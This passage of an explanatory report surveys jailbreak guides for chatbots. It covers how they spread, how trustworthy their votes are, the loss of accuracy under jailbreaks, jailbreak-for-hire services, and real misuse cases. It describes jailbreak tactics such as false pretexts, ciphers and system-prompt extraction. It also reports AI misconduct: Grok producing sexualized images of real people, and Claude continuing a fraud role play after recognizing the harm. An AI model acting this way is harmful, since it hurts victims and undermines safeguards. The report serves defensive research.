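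Shen and colleagues tested whether the prompts work, since popularity on a forum doesn't show that they do. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and tried each combination five times, making 107,250 attempts on each of six models. They also asked the questions without a jailbreak.

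| Model | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The first column is high because several categories, such as political lobbying and legal advice, covered questions that the models usually answered anyway. GPT-3.5 answered fewer of the lobbying questions with a jailbreak (90%) than when asked directly (97%). The illegal-activity questions are a better test. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of them when asked directly, 52% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the best one.

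The last column shows results for the most effective of the 55 prompts, and few readers would have known which one that was. On PaLM 2, a prompt chosen at random would have made very little difference, possibly because most of the prompts had been written for ChatGPT.

Shen and colleagues suggest that some clusters grew large because their prompts worked, but their own tests support this only weakly. When they tried 129 prompts from the smaller clusters on GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 64.4%, about four percentage points lower than for the larger clusters. Sixteen of these prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time, and a developer that watched only the famous jailbreaks would have missed them.

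Of the five prompts that passed 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the earliest had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. Updates did little to stop such prompts for much of 2023. The average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5% for the March version and 67.1% for the June version, then fell to 10.3% with the November update described earlier. Even then, three prompts from the smaller clusters, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, succeeded more than 80% of the time.

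### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies searched different places. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, used automated agents to collect prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter and security forums between January and May 2025. They had 198 prompts after removing near-duplicates. The table below shows where these came from, alongside the 2023 shares calculated from Shen and colleagues' counts. A dash means the study did not search there.

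| Source | Shen and colleagues, 2023 | Gasmi and colleagues, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 33% | 43% |
| Reddit | 30% | 31% |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 36% | – |
| Public datasets | under 1% | – |
| GitHub | – | 18% |
| Security forums | – | 8% |

The two studies support the conclusion that Discord and Reddit remained major sources of prompts more than two years after ChatGPT's release. They don't establish that Discord grew or that websites disappeared, because each study counted prompts only from the sources its researchers searched. If Gasmi and colleagues had included FlowGPT, all their other percentages would have been lower. The 2025 sample is also small, and some of the paper's counts conflict with one another.

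GitHub stores every revision of a file and lets other people copy and modify it, which suits a guide that changes whenever a developer patches a model. Gasmi and colleagues also describe a hypothetical jailbreak that moves from forums to GitHub, then to Discord and Twitter, and finally to Reddit, but they did not track any real prompt along this route.

Gasmi and colleagues ran the prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, where 2% of attempts produced clearly harmful content and about 45% got an ambiguous or partial answer. The contrast with 2023 is striking but hard to interpret, because the researchers put every prompt through 71 automatic transformations, such as translating or encoding it, and some of these may have broken prompts that worked in their original form.

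Hughes and colleagues found that members of the cybercrime forums had early success with jailbreaks but grew frustrated after late 2024. Members complained that methods were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because the downloaded files never change, although members considered these models slower and less useful. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

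People boast and complain on forums, so their posts don't measure how often jailbreaks fail, but they are consistent with developers by then finding shared jailbreaks faster than in 2023.

Far more people read guides than write them. In November 2026 Ackles and Whitson reported that a Reddit forum about jailbreaking Claude had 37,000 visitors and 148 contributions a week, or 250 visitors for every contribution. Some visitors were probably just curious, and others may have worked for AI companies. It is not known how many copied a jailbreak and used it, or how many did any harm with it.

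### Private channels

All of these studies collected material that an outsider could reach. Researchers found even the Discord servers in the 2023 collection through a public directory. The studies would have missed closed servers, direct messages and private group chats. Yet the interviews suggest that much of the work happened in group chats from the beginning, and users with a valuable jailbreak have the strongest reason to stay there.

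Prompts that stay private are missing from the figures for spread as well as from the totals. The 23-day average can include only clusters that eventually reached a website, so the true delay between discovery and wide publication is probably longer. The "Anarchy" prompts are known because the researchers happened to be on the right servers and the prompts eventually spread beyond them.

The research also covers languages other than English poorly. Shen and colleagues chose Reddit forums and Discord servers by searching for "ChatGPT", and Gasmi and colleagues monitored English-speaking Reddit forums. Neither collection can show how guides circulate among Chinese or Russian speakers, for example. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes XSS, a mainly Russian-language forum, but its searches were for particular open-weight models, not jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues used an archive of forum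 posts and chat-channel messages, but they give no separate figures for jailbreaks shared in the chat channels.

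## How do users rate the guides, and can the ratings be trusted?

Few people test every guide before choosing one, so most rely on other people's opinions. Users can vote prompts up or down on websites and forums, star repositories on GitHub, and comment that a prompt still works or that the AI developer has patched it. Some authors also post screenshots of a chatbot complying.

A good comment is more useful than a vote because it can include the model and the date. A star is vaguer than either, since people also star a repository just to find it again. Ratings are generally reasonable evidence that a prompt once got past a refusal, but much weaker evidence that it still does or that the answer was useful.

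### Votes on Jailbreak Chat

Jailbreak Chat, a website Alex Albert opened in early 2023, is the best-documented case because the Internet Archive kept copies of it. According to *JailbreaksOverTime*, logged-in users could change their vote at any time, and the site sorted prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), highest first.

A net vote count doesn't show how many people voted. A prompt with 400 upvotes and 390 downvotes would rank the same as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, even though the first had failed for about half its voters. A vote alone also doesn't show which model the voter used or what they asked it.

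Researchers have relied on votes too. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts from Jailbreak Chat, Reddit, Discord and elsewhere, and dropped prompts with negative votes, reasoning that they probably worked badly. This was a sensible shortcut, but they didn't test the dropped prompts, so their study can't show whether the voters were right.

Wei and colleagues came closer to checking whether the ratings can be trusted. They took the site's top two prompts by votes on April 13, 2023, and its top two by a separate "JB score", and tried all four on their 32 red-teaming requests. On GPT-4, the prompts got on-topic answers to 75%, 53%, 50% and 0% of the requests. On Claude v1.3, one got on-topic answers to 9% and the other three got none.

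The prompt that failed completely on GPT-4 was the evil confidant described earlier. GPT-4 was only a month old at the time, so the prompt may have earned much of its rating on the previous model. A high rating was a fair guide to how well three of the four prompts worked on GPT-4, but almost no guide to how well the prompts worked on Claude. Wei and colleagues did not test any low-rated prompts from the site, so it is unclear how well the votes separated prompts that work from those that don't.

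### How users might choose

To test detectors on a realistic stream of jailbreaks, *JailbreaksOverTime* had to simulate one, because it had no record of which Jailbreak Chat prompts people actually used. The simulation was based on 188 archived copies of the site, which covered 76 suitable prompts between February and December 2023.

The simulation has two types of user. Novices want anything that works and are most likely to come across famous prompts. Experienced users follow the latest jailbreaks and pick whatever is gaining attention. Each prompt *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ, which depends on its net votes *v*ᵢ:

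- For novices, *w*ᵢ is *v*ᵢ, or zero if the net votes are negative.
- For experienced users, *w*ᵢ is the rate at which *v*ᵢ is changing, or zero if it is falling.

A user then picks prompt *i* with probability *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₘ), where *m* is the number of prompts on the site.

Here is an invented example with three prompts:

| Prompt | Net votes | Chance a novice picks it | Votes gained recently | Chance an experienced user picks it |
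|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80% | 10 | 10% |
| B | 150 | 15% | 60 | 60% |
| C | 50 | 5% | 30 | 30% |

The researchers drew ten prompts for each day, and in each draw the user was equally likely to be a novice or experienced. In the example, A would average 45% of the draws, B 37.5% and C 17.5%.

The researchers assumed all of this about users rather than observing it, and they call their model simplified. Real users may also look for a prompt that suits their question, follow a friend's link or try several prompts in turn.

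The example does show how a ranking by net votes can be slow to reflect that a prompt has stopped working. Suppose the developer patches prompt A, which then loses 20 net votes a day while the totals for B and C stay the same. A would remain at the top of the list for another 32 days. Experienced users would drop it on the first day, but novices following the formula would keep picking it more often than any other prompt.

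### An answer is not always a useful answer

Someone who votes for a prompt may know only that the chatbot didn't refuse. Judging whether instructions for making a weapon are correct takes expertise that most voters lack. Many early research papers had the same weakness, because they counted any response without a refusal as a success.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters. They assembled 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers and had an AI model rate each response for how specific and how convincing it was. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, they calculated

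score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a response that cooperates but has nothing specific or convincing in it.

To check the method, they paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models to 17 types of jailbreak. Searching the responses for refusal phrases, as some earlier papers had done, overstated success by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale. It also ranked the jailbreaks badly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, so the jailbreaks it ranked higher tended to be less effective. The new method overstated success by only 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

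Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on all 313 questions. Most did far worse than the papers that introduced them had reported, and only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. However, choosing the best jailbreak for each question raised the average to 0.95, so an attacker willing to try all of them would have got a useful answer nearly every time.

The choice of test still matters in 2026. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into languages that are rare in training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a refusal counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when another AI model judged whether the responses were specific and convincing. This moved the method from first place to last. Of 50 responses the researchers read from one model, 31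 had merely translated the request back into English. The researchers had not checked the judging model against independent human labels, so the 2.7% is approximate, but the gap is too large for judging errors to explain much of it.

### The jailbreak tax

Even a convincing answer from a jailbroken model can be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy without grading dangerous answers such as bomb designs. The researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

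In some tests, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to refuse all questions about biology or mathematics. In others, they trained the model further to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and rewrote school maths problems to mention things like bombs and drug trafficking without changing the sums. They kept only problems that the model could solve when the rewording was equally odd but harmless, for example with unicorns in place of bombs.

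The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answers count towards its accuracy, so refusals do not increase the tax.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. Under a jailbreak in which a second AI model repeatedly rewrote the request, it solved roughly 8%, a relative drop in accuracy of about 91%. The largest relative drop in the study was 92%. The same method got past Claude 3.5 Haiku's safeguards more than 99% of the time, but the jailbreaks tested on that model reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

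Some jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of a model's answers only slightly. One of these filled the prompt with examples of a chatbot answering forbidden questions, but it got past the system prompt less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. Across all the methods, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how accurate the answers were. Two prompts could therefore deserve the same number of votes for getting answers but differ greatly in how often those answers were right.

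The rewriting method that did so badly here was one of the two most effective in the study by Souly and colleagues. Both results can be true, because a wrong answer can still be specific and convincing. The studies also used different tasks. Souly and colleagues asked questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, and a small error might not spoil such an answer, but a single slip in a maths problem makes the answer wrong.

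### Do stronger models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for much smaller versions of the model.

Anthropic researchers reached a different conclusion a year later in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models with harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to reason for as long as possible.

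Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used to disguise the request. Opus 4.5 could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that misreads a question will probably get it wrong. Jailbreaks that used role play or fake instructions reduced Haiku 4.5's performance a lot but the stronger models' very little. Zhu and colleagues also asked each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. This probably lowered their estimates of the performance loss compared with the earlier study.

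The jailbreak tax was higher for tasks that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge and 21.8% on a harder test that required several steps of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, since they had only five tests, and Nikolić and colleagues had found no such rise between school maths and competition problems. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, the tax on a version of Opus 4.6 averaged 40%. Jailbreaks that added more text to the request also tended to have a higher tax, which is a disadvantage for elaborate guides.

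The study covers one company's models, and most of the jailbreaks it tested would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. But an automated attack that did get past them reduced Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will make a model less capable, and they expect future models to lose even less capability.

A user's report that the model answered is poor evidence that the answer was correct if the model is weak, but much better evidence if it is strong, at least for questions of fact. As models have improved since 2023, this kind of rating has therefore probably become more useful to an attacker.

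### Updates, luck and reputation

A rating can also be wrong about whether the prompt gets an answer at all. Like posted success rates, votes go out of date when a developer updates the model, and developers don't list the jailbreaks they have fixed, so users have to guess. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) describes an attempt to reuse a published method that hid requests inside programming tasks, but ChatGPT now recognized the hidden text. The researchers could only guess that an update had fixed the weakness after the method was published. Choosing the newest prompt doesn't solve the problem, because Shen and colleagues found that the latest cluster of prompts in their collection was not necessarily more effective.

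Chance can produce contradictory reports even when nothing has changed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open-weight models 876 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Each model received each request 20 times, with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same outcome (a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer) every time.

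Larsen also compared five attempts at the same temperature, which is roughly like five people trying the same prompt. At the highest temperature, the outcome varied for 13% to 24% of requests. Some of this variation was error by the AI model that classified the responses. Still, two readers who try a prompt on the same day and with the same model could honestly disagree about whether it still works.

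A useless prompt can seem to work if someone tries it many times, because repeated attempts raise the chance of success even without a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, without a jailbreak, it gave no useful answers. When they made each request 100 times, it gave at least one answer that the judging model counted as useful for half of the requests. From their own informal reading of the answers, the researchers put the figure at about 42%. Someone who pasted in a useless prompt and kept pressing "regenerate" could have had similar results and credited the prompt. Votes from such users are counted together with votes from people who tried the prompt only once.

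Screenshots can also mislead, because the author chooses which attempt to show and where to crop it. Research papers can mislead in the same way. One study reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed a shortened answer that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers contained nothing usable about explosives.

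Authors also have reasons to exaggerate, because a well-known jailbreak can bring them attention and sometimes paid work. Metz reported that by April 2023, Albert's newsletter about prompts had several thousand followers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had shared one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and written that the company was considering paying people who found weaknesses. This shows how an author could benefit from a reputation for working jailbreaks, though not that Albert overstated anything. Souly and colleagues suspect that most jailbreak developers substantially exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work.

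Some ratings are fake. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that starred repositories in abnormal ways, and found that fake starring had surged in 2024. AI projects were among the main legitimate-looking beneficiaries, though the study did not look at jailbreak collections specifically. The fake stars attracted extra attention for less than two months and then became a liability. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories that spread phishing malware, so a person who downloads a jailbreak tool because of its star count may become the victim of an attack.

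## What harm do the guides do to the public?

A jailbreak that gets an accurate answer has not yet hurt anyone. Before a guide leads to harm, five things have to happen:

1. Someone finds the guide.
2. It works on a current model.
3. The answer is accurate enough to use.
4. The answer adds to what the person could already get elsewhere, for example from a search engine or a model without safeguards.
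5. The person acts on it.

A guide's readership is a poor measure of its harm, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 10,000 people find a guide, it works for 30% of them, and 80% of that group get an accurate answer, which makes 2,400 people. If 5% of those people learn something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and one in a hundred of them acts on it, the guide has led to about one harmful act.

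How hard each step is depends on the type of harm. A fake nude only has to be convincing, not accurate, and making it is already most of the offence. Someone who wants a biological weapon still has months of skilled work to do after reading the AI system's answer.

Much of the evidence about criminals covers only the early steps towards a crime, such as discussing jailbreaks or taking an interest in AI. In *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, ZeroFox (2026) reported talk of alleged jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 around their release in June, including a forum member who asked whether anyone had tested one. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed more than 160 cybercrime forum conversations from seven months and found growing curiosity about AI. Curious forum members may go on to commit crimes, but the threads rarely record whether they do.

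### Sexual images made without consent

In December 2025 the magazine WIRED found a Reddit thread in which users traded prompts and techniques for getting Google's Gemini to undress women in photos. As Mwende (2025) recounts in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, one user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user replied with a fake image of her in one. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED contacted the company. It had also banned the forum.

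In this case, people found the advice, and someone used a mainstream product to make a sexualized image of a real woman, then posted it. It isn't clear whether that person copied a prompt from the thread, and they may not have needed to. In WIRED's limited tests, basic prompts in plain English were enough to turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini deepfakes. The thread may have done more harm by connecting people who wanted such images with people willing to make them than by teaching any technique.

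Google told WIRED that it bans the use of its tools for sexually explicit content. OpenAI said that earlier that year it had loosened some restrictions on depicting adult bodies in nonsexual situations, but still prohibited altering a person's likeness without consent.

A Telegram group provides stronger evidence that sharing methods contributes to abuse. Its members look for ways around the safeguards of AI image generators and share what they find. According to Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, they use these methods mostly to harass, abuse and bully women. Emanuel Maiberg, a journalist at 404 Media, had been watching the group for a couple of years, so its members were sharing methods over a long period rather than in a single thread.

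Counts of posted images miss some of the abuse. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes people learning to make such images in private as the legal consequences of sharing them become more serious.

The best-measured case of harm did not depend on a guide. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual poses. X had a new one-click feature for editing images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gave a more cautious figure of at least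 1.8 million images of women. Most of these users seem simply to have asked, and the weak safeguards on this popular product did far more measurable damage than any known collection of jailbreak prompts.

Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which identifies child abuse material for British police, had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web. The foundation had found nothing as clearly illegal among the images Grok made on X. It is not known whether the people who made the dark-web images used a jailbreak.

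### Cybercrime and fraud

AI companies' threat reports describe attacks on real victims, but they rarely trace where an attacker's prompts came from. A company sees only the text a user sends, so a prompt copied from a guide looks the same as one the user wrote, unless an investigator recognizes it. So if a report doesn't mention a guide, that is only weak evidence that the attacker didn't use one.

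Google's *AI risk and resilience* says that in January 2025 the company found that hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had largely failed to get past Gemini's safeguards. By November some had succeeded. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a game in which people practise hacking, and got useful help. The attacker then used the same excuse for phishing and other tasks.

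An Iranian state group told Gemini that it was a student finishing a university project, or that it was writing a paper. It also asked for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key, and this disclosure helped Google disrupt the campaign. Both attackers claimed a false purpose, one of the oldest tactics in the guides. The first attacker seems to have found this tactic by trial and error, and Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions no shared guide in either case.

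OpenAI's cases from the same period look similar. IT Brew (2025) summarizes one in which accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals tried to use ChatGPT to develop password stealers and a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. The models refused clearly malicious requests. The summary mentions neither a jailbreak nor a guide. Criminals may not need either for much of their work, since a lot of the code in a malicious program is harmless on its own. Likewise, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and format data for worksheets.

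Google has found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and believes the attacker developed it with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, though Google may have stopped this in time. Because of this discovery, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is now out of date in concluding that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities.

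The most detailed cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026:

- A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties and media, and got into at least 14. From one campaign platform the activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider. In another attack they went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
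- A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it.

Anthropic mentions no shared jailbreak guide in its accounts of these attacks, but the attackers did use shared software. The activist, for instance, used a publicly available framework for organizing AI agents to carry out an attack. Like a guide, such a framework packages an expert's method so that other people can reuse it. But its main purpose is to give tools and a plan to a model that already complies, not to overcome a model's refusals. Attackers also stole API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, so that someone else would be billed and suspected.

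Fraud can also work without any request that looks harmful. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, they talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep chatting. The studio's system prompt looked like an ordinary companion role play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but carried on. The studio seems to have written its own instructions.

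Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases for its reports, which probably makes guides look rarer than they are. A beginner who copied a prompt from Reddit to write one phishing email would be unlikely to appear in them. The reports are good evidence that capable attackers can succeed without guides, but they don't show how many minor crimes involve a guide.

### Buying a jailbreak ready-made

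Some sellers do the jailbreaking for their customers. The customer pays for a subscription and types a question, and the seller either sends it to a commercial model with a jailbreak or runs it on an open-weight model without safeguards. The customer doesn't have to find a guide, understand it or replace it when it stops working.

Kriminal.ai is a service of this kind on the open web, where Google's search engine lists it. It advertises a chatbot with no filters and denies being a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model. The security firm behind ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined the site's code and found that it was almost exactly that. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) lists its prices:

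| Tier | Monthly price | Messages a month (claimed) | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | Standard mode only |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | Adds a "conspiracy" mode |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | Adds role play, live search and code |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | Adds image generation |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | Adds four agents for tasks such as tracing money and inventing identities |

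The code lists xAI's Grok as the main model for all chats. When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona and name its model, it identified itself as Grok 4. It also disclosed its system prompt, which was meant to override the model's safety rules.

SecureWorld treats the link to Grok as confirmed by two methods. ThreatDown calls the chatbot's own answers only suggestive, since the operators could make it answer anything. The answers and the code also point to different versions of Grok, as the code lists only Grok 3 models. Grok 3 dates from early 2025, so if the code is right, ThreatDown exaggerates when it warns that frontier AI now costs criminals $12.99 a month. The code also lists Claude for long documents, but it doesn't show how Kriminal got access to Claude, and the chatbot did not confirm using it.

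ThreatDown's tests identified what Kriminal runs on but did not measure how accurately it answers criminal requests, and the article describes no victims. Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are true, users have sent an average of about eight messages each, while a Ghost subscriber could send 1,800 a month. Many users may have tried it once out of curiosity.

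Luciferus is an AI service that its seller advertised in August 2026 on Exploit, a hacking forum, as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos believes, with low confidence, that it is built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The forum advertisement gives monthly prices of $35, $55 and $75, but the service's website lists $22, $34.75 and $47.14 for tiers with different names. Sophos could not explain the discrepancy.

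Sophos researchers asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple remote-access trojan and received source code with an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether the malware works. Luciferus is more stable than a guide because the seller runs the model, so no outside developer can patch it.

Sellers have reasons to exaggerate both their product and its originality. Google found that Xanthorox, sold as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial services. *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed* summarizes an earlier study in which one service took in more than $28,000 in two months, even though most such services weren't very good at the tasks the researchers tried.

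The customers can also become victims. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' questions to a different model, installed software that stole their Claude logins, and sold the logins to other resellers.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A person who jailbreaks a model for help with a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so most readers of a guide could do little with the answer. But a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The most important factor is therefore capability gain, which is what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.

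Anthropic judges that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were far from able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Its September 2026 report includes five cases of scientists whose work could have supported weapons development. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them meant harm, and much of the research could also help produce vaccines or medicines.

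In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The requests came through a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer responded by using a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

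The remaining two cases involved toxins, which are closer to chemical weapons because they don't spread from person to person. The classifiers mostly let this work through. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to screen an expert's research on new compounds.

In the five cases, the users hid their location, bought access from resellers or switched to another model. None of the cases was an attack, and Anthropic doesn't mention a shared jailbreak guide in any of them. All five come from one company, and Anthropic believes no AI company had published such evidence before. Other developers may know of cases they haven't disclosed.

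Tests that use chemical questions also fall far short of showing harm. For instance, nobody in the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues tried to make any of the substances.

### Do guides add much to what is already available?

Sceptics argue that most of what a jailbreak provides is available without one, and some evidence supports them. A person with an internet connection could answer the forbidden questions that Souly and colleagues used. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* points out that models without safeguards are also easy to find. SiliconANGLE cites a count of 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose publishers labelled them uncensored or something similar. Users downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, though many of those downloads were probably for harmless purposes and one person can account for several.

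Attackers use open-weight models. In June 2025 Google identified malware that the Russian state group APT28 was using against Ukraine. The malware prompted a Qwen model to write commands for collecting documents from infected computers. The prompts that Google Threat Intelligence Group published look like routine office administration and contain no jailbreak.

The argument that this information is already available online is more convincing when people want facts than when they want an AI to do work for them. A web search can explain how a type of attack is done, but it won't scan hundreds of systems, write the code and sort the stolen data. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. The techniques were familiar, but AI let one person do more with them.

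A guide that makes misuse easier can also cause harm, even if it reveals nothing new. Tools for making fake nudes existed long before Grok's editing feature, yet users made millions of images with it within days, which is hard to explain by the sceptics' reasoning. This was partly because X also supplied the photos and an audience, but it seems clear that many people will do something harmful only if it is easy.

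Open-weight models are also not as good as the best closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that they trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity. ReliaQuest, a security company, found that criminals still prefer frontier models for higher-quality output and deep research, and that jailbreak prompts for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT keep circulating for this reason. One criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, without success. That effort suggests the criminal did not think a free model would be as good.

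The gap of six or seven months between closed and open-weight models limits how long a guide can give people abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Suppose closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models match it in July. A jailbreak found in February gives its users about five months' head start, but one found in August doesn't help them get that ability because they could already use an open-weight model. The next closed model may have new abilities, though, which would make a working jailbreak valuable again.

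Jailbreaks may also be helping to close the gap. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of secretly training their models on Claude's reasoning, which is normally hidden. It says one company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning, and reused the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, but if it is right, rival models have gained some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. One of them is Qwen, which has open-weight versions that anyone can run without a guide.

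## What can a jailbreak cost the developer?

A jailbreak can harm a developer even if nobody uses it to hurt anyone. In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its users for more than two weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the restriction as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier AI model.

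Anthropic had repeatedly said that its Mythos models were too good at hacking for general release, and from April it let only selected companies use them. The case for offering Fable 5 to the general public therefore depended on its safeguards.

### Pliny's claim and Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Shortly afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots as evidence, along with what appeared to be the model's system prompt.

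Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. After examining the examples, it concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had persuaded the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse.

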